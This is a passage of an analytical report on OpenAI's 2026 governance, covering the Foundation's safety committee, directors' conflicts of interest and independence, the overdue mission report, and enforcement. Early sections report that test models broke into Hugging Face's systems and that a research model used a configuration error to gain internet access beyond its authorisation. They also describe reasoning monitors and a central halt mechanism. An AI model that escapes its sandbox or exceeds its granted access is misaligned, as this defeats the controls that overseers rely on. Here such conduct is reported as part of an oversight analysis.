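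OpenAI has monitoring systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't run them on these tests. It later found that the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that such monitoring requires extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. That may be right, but how much computing power to use for monitoring dangerous tests is a question that paragraph 8 would cover if it came before the directors.

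### Pauses, a withheld model and the November rules

OpenAI slowed down several times after the incident. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks all reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated its new Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it had given that rating. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. 凤凰网 reports that the safety committee had the final say over the release, but doesn't explain how the committee decided.

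Astra also exposed a gap in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It contained no specific safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had rated Astra Critical without adding them, and was improvising safeguards instead. OpenAI had written in 2024 that the committee would approve its integrated safety framework. If that meant the Preparedness Framework, the committee shares responsibility for the missing safeguards.

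Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had resumed it by late October. It also decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also attributes the decision to OpenAI, not to the committee.

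These decisions slowed OpenAI down and cost it money, and they support Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). They are weaker evidence of the committee's power. Managers may have acted entirely on their own initiative, or they may have expected the committee to object, in which case its veto worked without being used. OpenAI could tell the public which it was without revealing anything about the models.

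OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out broader safety rules for research, use by staff and public release. The rules require a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI now runs its most advanced training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

No board committee can meet in 35 seconds, so staff and automatic systems have to handle emergencies. The committee is better suited to deciding in advance what should trigger a stop and checking afterwards whether staff followed the rules. It could also help decide when work resumes. A second opinion would have been valuable in July, when OpenAI restarted its tests after fixing only part of the problem. OpenAI promised in August to clarify who can stop a run or approve restarting it, but its post didn't give the committee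 a role in either decision.

A proposal from September might make the committee's job easier, because a director can question a written argument much more easily than the raw records of an experiment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", so it may be some way off.

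### Whether part-time directors can oversee this work

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face incident. The committee then had four members, all part-time. Not For Private Gain doubts that such a committee can oversee work like this without dedicated staff, which the Foundation seems to lack. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September.

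Taylor gave a version of OpenAI's answer at the trial in May, when he was asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He replied that the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He had a point about research, because a second set of laboratories inside the Foundation would be wasteful. But his description of the nonprofit left out the oversight that OpenAI had promised two states seven months earlier.

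OpenAI can also argue that the committee has plenty of expert help. The committee hears from the Group's safety teams, and the Foundation can borrow the Group's employees without charge. The company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings on the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September.

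The criticism that members of OpenAI's safety committee serve part-time is less serious than the criticism that they rely on management for information. Part-time directors on audit committees oversee the accounts of the world's largest companies without being expected to check invoices themselves. But the audit committee of a company listed in the US chooses the outside auditor, who reports to it directly. OpenAI's safety committee has no publicly known equivalent. It depends heavily on what managers and their staff decide to tell it, and in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in some of the managers didn't know what their own colleagues had seen.

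The outside assessors who began work at OpenAI in November could fill part of this gap. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, that will work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They would help the committee most if they reported their findings directly to it, including findings that managers disputed. The Group may already be lending the committee staff under the private support agreement, in which case the critics are wrong about the committee's resources. OpenAI could show this by publishing how many people work for the committee and whom they report to.

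## Conflicts of interest and the independence of directors

A director has a conflict of interest when their other interests or duties could sway a decision they make for the organisation. Such a conflict could lead even a fully informed director to make a bad decision about a dangerous model. A director can have a conflict without having done anything wrong.

Some conflicts come from a personal stake. Altman, for example, owns part of a fusion company that hopes to sell electricity to OpenAI. Other conflicts come from duties to two organisations. Nine people owe loyalty to both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, whose interests sometimes differ, and this would be a conflict even if none of them stood to gain financially. The usual remedies work much better for personal stakes than for duties to two organisations.

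### The usual remedies and their limits

The mildest remedy is disclosure, in which a director tells the board about the interest. Colleagues can then discount the director's advice, but the director stays in the meeting, and colleagues can't allow for interests they don't know about. The House Oversight Committee (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote to Altman that OpenAI's old board had known little about his investments. According to the newspaper, the gaps in the board's knowledge made it "impossible to understand" how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals.

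Recusal goes further, because the director stays out of both the discussion and the vote. The organisation then loses that person's knowledge. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models. The Foundation announced that in his government role he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the conflict, but the government can no longer use him for the work he knows best.

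A board can also leave the decision to directors who have no stake in it. This works if there are enough of them, if they learn all the facts, and if they are willing to refuse a colleague who may also be their chief executive. They usually see only the deal proposed to them, not the deals nobody pursued.

### Nine people on both boards

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Since September 2026, nine of its 11 directors have sat on both. The table lists all 11, with the commercial ties that Not For Private Gain identified shortly before Christiano joined.

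| Foundation director | Also on the Group's board? | Commercial tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
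| David Vélez | Yes | Runs the digital bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs the financial company BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | No, observer only | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | No, observer only | Joined later |

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reportedly suggested that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, a proposal that shows how the two organisations' interests can diverge. If OpenAI Group issued new shares for this, every owner's stake would shrink by a twentieth, and the Foundation's would fall from, say, 26% to 24.7%. If the Foundation gave up some of its own shares instead, its stake would fall to 21% and the other investors would lose nothing. The charity should therefore prefer the first method and the other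 stockholders the second. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't ruled out using the Foundation's shares. Nine directors would have to consider the interests of both the charity and the other stockholders.

In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed from their businesses. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the Foundation saved the Group's investors some money.

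OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards see what the business's directors see, while a wholly separate Foundation board would depend even more on managers for information. Parent companies also routinely put their own people on their subsidiaries' boards. This does little harm when the parent owns the whole subsidiary, but other investors own about three quarters of OpenAI Group.

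Delaware's Supreme Court dealt with a similar overlap between boards in Weinberger v. UOP (1983). Signal owned just over half of UOP and bought the rest for $21 a share. Two directors of both companies had used UOP's information to work out that even $24 would be a good price for Signal, and UOP's outside directors never saw their study. The court held that a person who sits on two boards owes full loyalty to each company. It added that the result might have been entirely different if UOP had let an independent committee negotiate.

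The Foundation could follow that advice by handing decisions about the Group to a committee of Kolter and Christiano with its own lawyers. If all nine dual directors recused themselves, those two would normally be too few for a valid vote of the full board. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the Foundation's board has separate lawyers.

California obtained a more modest commitment. Under paragraph 21 of the agreement with the California Attorney General, directors who sit on both boards must attend yearly training on the duties they owe to each. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so an employee of the business helps teach the charity's directors when to put the charity's interests first.

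According to the paragraph, the training is meant to ensure that directors' duties "are to the mission, not to private or other interests". That is right for the Foundation but too simple for the Group, whose directors must also weigh stockholders' interests on everything except safety and security. Training can remind directors which duty applies to a decision, but it helps less when both apply and they conflict.

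### Whether Christiano's appointment was enough

The 2025 agreements gave OpenAI a year to slightly reduce the overlap between its two boards, but California and Delaware worded this differently. Under California's paragraph 14, "at least one current" director of the nonprofit (now the Foundation), besides the safety committee's chair, must serve only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice asked for at least two directors, including the chair, who don't serve on the Group's board.

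Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. He and Kolter are the two directors Delaware required. His appointment may also meet California's requirement, depending on how the word "current" is interpreted.

If "current" refers to the people who were directors in October 2025, one of the seven who then sat on both boards had to give up a seat at the Group, and none did so to meet this requirement. The rest of the agreement favours this reading. Paragraph 3 refers to the mission "as currently codified", which plainly means at the time of the agreement. The word would also be redundant on any other reading, since everyone serving on a board is a current director. OpenAI seems to have understood the commitment this way too, because it wrote on its structure page that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's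 board, and only someone already a director could make that transition.

Alternatively, "current" could mean serving when the deadline arrives. Delaware worked with California on the review but left the word out, which suggests that the officials cared about the number of separate directors rather than who they were. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is hostile to OpenAI, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, though "just barely". Its publisher is probably EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations. The page mentions "our" letter of May 2026 to Bonta, and the coalition sent him one that month, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

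The strict reading fits California's words better, but the appointment serves the purpose of those words at least as well. A director who had just left the Group's board would have been reviewing decisions he or she had helped make. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 but has never been a Group director. Under the strict reading, eight people would have sat on both boards instead of nine, still a large majority of the Foundation's directors.

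OpenAI increased that majority in July by appointing Vélez and Vince to both boards. It could have met the requirement then by appointing either of them only to the Foundation's board.

### Altman's investments

On 12 May 2026 Elon Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest were $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs. Altman had already sold his shares in one of the nine companies, Reddit.

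Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, which makes these conflicts more serious. If OpenAI overpaid a company he partly owned, he would share in that company's gain without directly sharing in OpenAI's loss.

The most serious case is Helion, which is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant and has no revenue. Altman first invested in 2015 and put in another $375 million in 2021. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. OpenAI and Helion signed an agreement on future energy supplies in 2024, and Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and didn't sign it. He left Helion's board in March 2026, while the companies were discussing a larger agreement.

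These statements are consistent with each other, since Altman could have recommended Helion in 2022 and then stayed out of the negotiations. But his recusal would then not have covered the choice of Helion, and the people who took over would have been negotiating with a company that their chief executive had already picked and praised.

The House Oversight Committee wrote, again citing The Wall Street Journal, that Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its earlier value. The paper value of Altman's stake would have risen from $1.7 billion to more than $10 billion. To judge his conflict of interest, the board would have had to consider the valuation as well as the amount invested.

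The newspaper also reported that some employees avoided an internal chat channel about the investment because they worried that their comments might end up in court. Directors without a stake in a deal need frank advice from staff, and some staff were apparently afraid to put theirs in writing.

Altman used the word "recusal" more loosely when he testified about Reddit, which agreed to supply content to OpenAI in May 2024. His Reddit holdings had been worth more than $600 million on the day the company went public that year. Musk's lawyer said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that the board would approve any final terms and that "I had other people in the room with me", and he called this a "standard corporate recusal". Recusal in the ordinary sense would have kept him out of the negotiations. He described approval by other directors, which is a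 weaker safeguard because they judged terms that he had helped to negotiate.

OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, a chip maker, has drawn almost as much attention as Helion. Reuters puts it at $10 billion and the *OpenAI Report Card* at $20 billion. OpenAI would eventually receive 11% of Cerebras as it bought computing power, according to Newcomer's *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving*. Altman's stake was worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025. After Cerebras went public in May 2026, his roughly 89,000 shares were worth $27.6 million, and the roughly 78,000 held by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were worth $24 million. The *OpenAI Report Card* says D'Angelo also holds shares, but Reuters and Newcomer mention only Altman and Brockman.

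The Cerebras shares gave Altman only a weak motive. Even after they rose in value, they made up less than 1% of his fortune, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion, and OpenAI itself stood to gain from them. Altman should still have disclosed them, because the board should judge whether a stake is too small to matter. But critics who list Cerebras beside Helion treat very different conflicts as equal.

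Altman rejects the accusation of self-dealing, and the jury never ruled on it. The evidence does suggest a further weakness in recusal, because the decision passes to the conflicted person's colleagues, who may share the conflict. Brockman disclosed in court that he holds stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). If Brockman replaced Altman in talks with one of those start-ups, he might also profit from the other side's success.

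Brockman's nearly $30 billion stake in OpenAI gives him a strong reason to protect the company from a bad deal, but also to favour profit when it conflicts with the mission. He isn't a director, but the directors depend on executives like him for advice.

### Directors who run OpenAI's customers

Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, a start-up that sells AI agents for customer service. In February 2024 he promised to recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap" (Robison, 2024, *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*).

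Taylor, OpenAI's chair, has made a broad promise to stay out of decisions where his company, Sierra, gives him a conflict of interest. Sierra builds on OpenAI's models, so it has an interest in their price and in who gets new ones first. OpenAI also sells agents to businesses, which makes it a possible competitor. Taken literally, the promise requires Taylor to stay out of decisions about a large part of OpenAI's commercial business, but if he applies it only to contracts with Sierra itself, it covers much less than he said. OpenAI could show how he applies it by publishing a list of the decisions he stayed out of, but there is no public sign of one.

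Vélez and Vince have a similar but milder conflict. When the OpenAI Foundation announced their appointments, it described their careers and charitable work at length but did not mention that their companies, Nubank and BNY, are OpenAI customers. That information was already public, since OpenAI profiles both companies on its website.

A customer usually wants low prices, dependable service and early access to new models. The desire for early access could matter if the Group's directors had to decide whether to delay a release. But the head of a large bank seems very unlikely to accept a dangerous model to save a few months on a software project, and customers can also suffer if a model goes wrong.

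### Who decides that a director is independent

On its structure page, OpenAI describes every Foundation director except Altman as independent. The Group must have a majority of independent directors. Under paragraph 15, employees and managers do not count as independent, and anyone else's independence is left to "the determination of the PBC Board", meaning the Group's own directors.

Eight of the Group's nine known directors would be independent if the only test were having no job at OpenAI. If every tie in the table above ruled a director out, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would be left, two short of a majority. Whether the Group complies therefore depends on how its board judges these ties, which six of the nine directors have themselves.

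Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point. That seems too harsh, because the agreement lets the board decide, and a board could reasonably conclude that buying software doesn't compromise a bank's chief executive. A fairer complaint is that OpenAI hasn't explained what standard the board uses.

Stock exchanges also leave the final judgment to a company's board, but they set limits that the board can't waive. On the New York Stock Exchange, a director isn't independent if he or she works for a company that does too much business with the listed one. The limit is $1 million or 2% of the annual revenue of the director's company, whichever is greater, in any of the last three years. A bank with $20 billion in revenue could pay OpenAI $400 million a year without its chief executive failing this test. For a start-up with $100 million in revenue, the limit would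 be $2 million. Taylor and D'Angelo may therefore be more likely to fail than Vélez and Vince, although OpenAI hasn't published what any of their companies pay.

Nasdaq's test would be much easier for all four to pass. Its limit is $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater. For a customer's payments to OpenAI, with yearly revenue of $30 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion.

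A listing might not require the Group to have a majority of independent directors. Both exchanges exempt a company from that rule if someone else holds more than half of the voting power for electing its directors. The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors, so the Group would probably qualify. Paragraph 15 would then be the only rule requiring a majority, and the Group's board would still be applying it. But the Group would have to name its independent directors and describe the kinds of relationships the board had considered.

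These tests also measure only part of the independence a nonprofit needs. Exchanges designed them to protect stockholders from managers, so they measure whether a director is too close to the company's management or business partners. The Foundation needs some directors who are independent of OpenAI Group as a whole. Seligman has no listed commercial tie and would probably pass any exchange's test, but she owes duties to the Group's stockholders.

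### The policy that officials have asked to see

When OpenAI announced Altman's return to the board in March 2024, it also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. Little about the policy is public beyond the yearly disclosure form and the audit committee's role in reviewing conflicts, including Altman's.

Outsiders don't know how large an interest must be before the committee reviews it, or whether a conflicted executive is barred from proposing a deal, negotiating it or only voting on it. These details matter for Helion and Reddit. Altman's account of the Reddit deal describes compliance if the policy lets an executive negotiate as long as the board approves the result, but a breach if it requires full recusal.

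Paragraph 16 of the California agreement doesn't require OpenAI to publish the policy. It does require three committees of only independent directors at the Group, one each for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committees existed.

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether charities' money is being used to inflate the value of companies in which the charities' executives or directors have a stake. He asked for a briefing on the work of OpenAI's audit committee and every conflict-of-interest policy for directors and officers since 2015, all by 22 May. If OpenAI complied in full, the House committee now has both the 2024 policy and the older one that journalists had requested.

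Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They asked the commission to examine OpenAI's filings closely before any listing and to make sure investors could read about executives' dealings with the company. They argued that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of the shares because the funds hold investments that would automatically include a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI didn't immediately respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026), and the commission declined to comment to Reuters.

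The letter is an accusation, not a finding, and it relies on the same reported dealings that came up at the trial. It is also meant to protect future owners of OpenAI's shares, whereas California and Delaware are supposed to protect the charity's beneficiaries. These aims coincide in the case of Helion, because overpaying a supplier would hurt both investors and the mission. But they can conflict over the overlapping boards, since a pension fund that owned shares in OpenAI Group would have little reason to object if the Foundation's directors favoured the business.

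## Public reports on progress toward the mission

California and Delaware required OpenAI Group to demonstrate its progress toward the mission in a report. Paragraph 17 of the California agreement requires the report to be fully public and published at least once a year. In early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring, there was still no public sign of the first report.

A report on progress toward the mission could describe a company's good works, such as a faster way to track an epidemic. It could also cover governance by explaining who made a decision, what they knew and why they chose as they did, so that outsiders can check whether the right people were in charge. Any company can describe its good works, whether or not a nonprofit controls it. To learn whether the OpenAI Foundation's control made a difference in July 2026, for example, readers would need to know who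 let the hacking tests resume and whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

### Whether OpenAI's report is late

Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI hadn't published a report, and expected one soon because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. If the deadline is counted from the closing, the report was due by 28 October 2026 and is now more than five weeks late.

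The agreement sets no deadline for the first report. Paragraph 17 requires reports "at least annually", whereas paragraph 14 gave OpenAI one year from the restructuring to have another director who serves only the Foundation. OpenAI could argue that one report per calendar year is enough, which would give it until 31 December. It could also argue that companies normally report on a year after it has ended, which would move the first report into 2027.

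The October date is the most natural reading, since a duty to report at least annually should produce a report within a year of taking effect. The 2027 reading is hard to defend because it would leave the public without a report for more than 14 months. OpenAI doesn't appear to have presented any of its long posts about the Hugging Face incident and its new safety rules as the report California required, though they contain a lot of useful detail and OpenAI might argue that they already count as public reports.

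A few weeks' delay would do little harm if the report turned out to be informative, especially about the Hugging Face incident.

### The eight topics

In September, five authors from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, published Not For Private Gain's list of eight governance topics for the report to cover. The table compares these requests with what the public already knows from other sources.

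| Topic | What the authors asked OpenAI to disclose | What the public knows without the report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of "safety and security" | The contract wording that defines the committee's approval right | Only the general terms in the 2025 agreements |
| The committee's use of its powers | When and how it delayed models or required safeguards, and whether it reviewed the Pentagon contract | Kolter's testimony about two formal delays |
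| The committee's resources | Its money, staff and access to technology, with numbers | No dedicated staff that anyone outside has found |
| News of incidents | How OpenAI told the committee about them, and what it did in response | OpenAI's statements that it briefed the committee after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Dual duties | Cases in which directors' two duties conflicted, what they decided, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers | That directors on both boards must attend yearly training |
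| The promise to stop competing | Whether it still stands, and how OpenAI has prepared to carry it out | That the Charter still contained it in September |
| A stock-market listing | Whether the Foundation's powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive | The approval and notice rules in the California agreement |
| Directors' independence | Who counts as independent at OpenAI Group, by what standard, and who sits on its three independent committees | That the Group's board makes the judgment |

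Without this information, even careful outsiders have to guess whether a company has kept its commitments. Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in the 2025 agreements and rated OpenAI "compliant" on five and "presumed compliant" on eight others, usually because it found neither a breach nor proof that OpenAI had done what it promised. For example, it had no information about how often OpenAI's leaders met the attorneys general or what they discussed.

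OpenAI could cover some of the eight topics in a sentence each, such as the status of its promise to stop competing. The request for numbers on the committee's resources is more demanding but perhaps the most useful. Yearly staff figures, such as three in one year and eight in the next, would let readers follow changes that a phrase like "appropriate support" would not show.

OpenAI has a better case for discretion about the committee's decisions. A detailed account of a security weakness could help attackers, and directors may speak less freely if they expect their discussions to be published. But Kolter has already said in open court how many formal delays there were, and no harm from this has come to light. OpenAI could also report how long each delay lasted and what kind of problem caused it, without naming the model.

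Paragraph 17 probably doesn't oblige OpenAI to cover any of this. It requires a report on progress toward the mission, which OpenAI could try to demonstrate with examples of people its products have helped. Ebrahim (2026) notes that a public benefit corporation's board largely decides what to report. Not For Private Gain argues that the report should cover the nonprofit's oversight because that oversight is perhaps the most important way to keep the business to its mission. That is a good reason for OpenAI to cover oversight, but it doesn't make leaving it out a breach.

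OpenAI Group also has a duty to report, so the business would be describing how well its own overseers supervise it. Most of the Foundation's directors sit on the Group's board and would therefore have an interest in a favourable account. A section written and signed by Kolter and Christiano, who do not sit on that board, would be more credible.

### Anthropic's report

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware requires only a statement to stockholders every two years, but Anthropic has promised a public report every year. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote in the foreword that the company had made significant progress but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

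The assessment has five parts, which Anthropic calls pillars. Each is a state of the world that the company wants to help bring about. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page defines them roughly as follows.

| Pillar | What success would mean |
|---|---|
| The technical problems of AI safety are solved | Developers can build and use powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm |
| AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law | Developers everywhere follow safe practices, which industry norms sustain and regulators enforce |
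| AI strengthens democracy and global stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace |
| AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | Unprecedented economic growth allows every person to pursue a good life |
| AI's benefits are shared by everyone | The benefits reach people everywhere, and so do the opportunities |

These goals are ambitious, and stating them lets critics measure the company against them from year to year. But they are mostly beyond one company's control. Anthropic can't pass laws or decide whether democracies lead in AI, and Amodei acknowledged that in some areas the company will succeed only by working with others. If there is no progress on a pillar, readers will struggle to tell whether Anthropic or governments did too little. The first pillar is the best test of Anthropic's own conduct, because the company decides how safely it builds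 its models.

Amodei's foreword mainly cites good works as evidence, often with numbers. The World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude to produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that had previously taken up to a day. Security specialists used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. In Burkina Faso, Claude helped an aid organisation turn clinic registers into dashboards, which showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present.

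Most of these claims are specific enough for a journalist to check with the organisations involved, but they are less useful as measures of success. Readers can't tell from the number of flaws found how many have been fixed, and the aid workers in Burkina Faso were still investigating the gap that the dashboards had revealed. The examples also don't cover choices that the board had to make, such as whether to release a profitable model before a safety problem was fully understood.

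Anthropic made a more revealing admission in its Risk Reports, a separate series that assesses the danger from its models. It discovered that it had run 133 million chats with contractors without its usual filters against bioweapons requests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it then corrected its February 2026 assessment, raising its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the danger in practice, but said the discovery made other unknown problems of the same kind more likely. Readers can use a correction like this, unlike a list of successes, to judge how much confidence to place in the next assessment.

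Anthropic's main public benefit report ends with about two pages of commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. Paragraph 17 doesn't require OpenAI to include a similar commentary, but adding one would be sensible.

Outsiders would learn more about governance from a commentary like this if the trustees wrote about their own decisions. None of the five pillars concerns how Anthropic's board or the trust works, so the assessment has no natural place for disagreements between trustees and managers, or for the trustees' reasons for choosing a particular director. If the trustees only gave their view of the company's progress, they would add an independent opinion on its good works, which has some value. But outsiders would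 still not know what the trustees had asked managers to change, or whether the managers had done it.

### The Foundation's $167 billion

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, also has to report on itself in a yearly tax return. In its return for 2025, it valued its holdings in OpenAI Group at about $167 billion at the end of the year. It awarded about $41 million in grants that year. The New York Times published the holdings figure on 1 December 2026, and other coverage seems to depend on that article. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026) found only one outlet that had reported the story independently.

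IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that the total makes the Foundation the largest US charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026). About 16% of the total is the estimated value of rights to more shares, apparently the Foundation's warrant, which may never pay out.

The Foundation's 2025 grants equaled less than 0.03% of its holdings, but the comparison is unfair because it received its present stake only in late October. Its giving has since grown quickly. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, and IT之家 reports that by December it had approved that much within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

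Not For Private Gain still considered the planned $1 billion low. It was less than 1% of the Foundation's assets, while a private foundation has to pay out about 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. The Foundation is exempt from that rule because it is a public charity, and it would probably have to sell shares in an unlisted company to raise that much. But the critics also pointed out that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, money spent soon on preparing for AGI should do more good than money spent in ten years.

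These figures don't show whether the Foundation controls OpenAI Group, because its Class N stock would carry the same power if its holdings were worth $1 billion. They also don't show what share of the company the Foundation owns. If it still owned 26% at the end of 2025, its $140.2 billion of equity implies that the whole company was worth about $539 billion, but a smaller stake in a more valuable company could also be worth $140.2 billion. OpenAI then raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that the Foundation's stake would be worth $221.5 billion if it remained at 26%, or about $190 billion if all the new money had bought new shares and reduced the stake to 22.3%.

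In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by a further 50% above a set baseline. Although the fund would be a large shareholder, Anthropic owns it outright and therefore controls it, whereas OpenAI is controlled by its charity. Anthropic also chose not to make the fund a charity, to keep more freedom in how it gives money away, so the public will have no right to a yearly tax return like the one that revealed the Foundation's $167 billion.

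Attention to the Foundation's money can also obscure its oversight of the business. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) describes "two sides of the foundation's role", its financial interests in OpenAI and its grants, but doesn't mention this oversight. The OpenAI Foundation's own home page presents its grant programmes, such as those for life sciences and for resilience to AI's risks. Not For Private Gain expects OpenAI's overdue report to feature these grants prominently. That would be an odd way to meet paragraph 17, which concerns the progress of OpenAI Group, because the grants come from the Foundation.

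The Foundation can afford the oversight staff it appears to lack. Twenty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 1% of the grants it approved in those eight months. It could also borrow the Group's staff for free, though people on the Foundation's own payroll might find it easier to criticise the business.

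## Who can enforce a nonprofit's commitments

If OpenAI Group never publishes its report on progress toward the mission, almost nobody can sue it. The report is for the public, but members of the public aren't parties to the California agreement and own no part of the charity.

Accountability means having to explain one's decisions to someone who can learn the facts and impose a consequence. A newspaper can learn facts and embarrass a company, but the company can decline to comment. A court can impose a sanction, but only if the case is brought by someone with standing, the right to have a court hear a claim. Plaintiffs usually get standing by showing that the defendant harmed them in particular. A charity that neglects its mission rarely harms anyone that directly, so enforcement depends heavily on the attorneys general.

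| Possible enforcer | What it can learn | Must OpenAI explain itself? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | What OpenAI reports in meetings and notices; records he subpoenas | Yes | Sue under charity law, the 2025 agreement or general business law |
| Delaware's attorney general | Advance notice of major governance changes; records she demands | Yes | Sue over directors' duties or broken conditions |
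| The IRS | Tax returns and anything it finds in an audit | On tax matters | Revoke the tax exemption; tax insiders who took too much |
| OpenAI Group's stockholders | A benefit statement every two years; some company records | Partly | Sue, if they own enough shares |
| Donors and rivals | What a court makes OpenAI hand over | Only in a lawsuit | Seek a court order or money, if they have standing |
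| The Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony it demands | On consumer matters | Seek orders and, in some cases, penalties |
| Employees | What they see at work | No | Inform an official |

### What California can enforce

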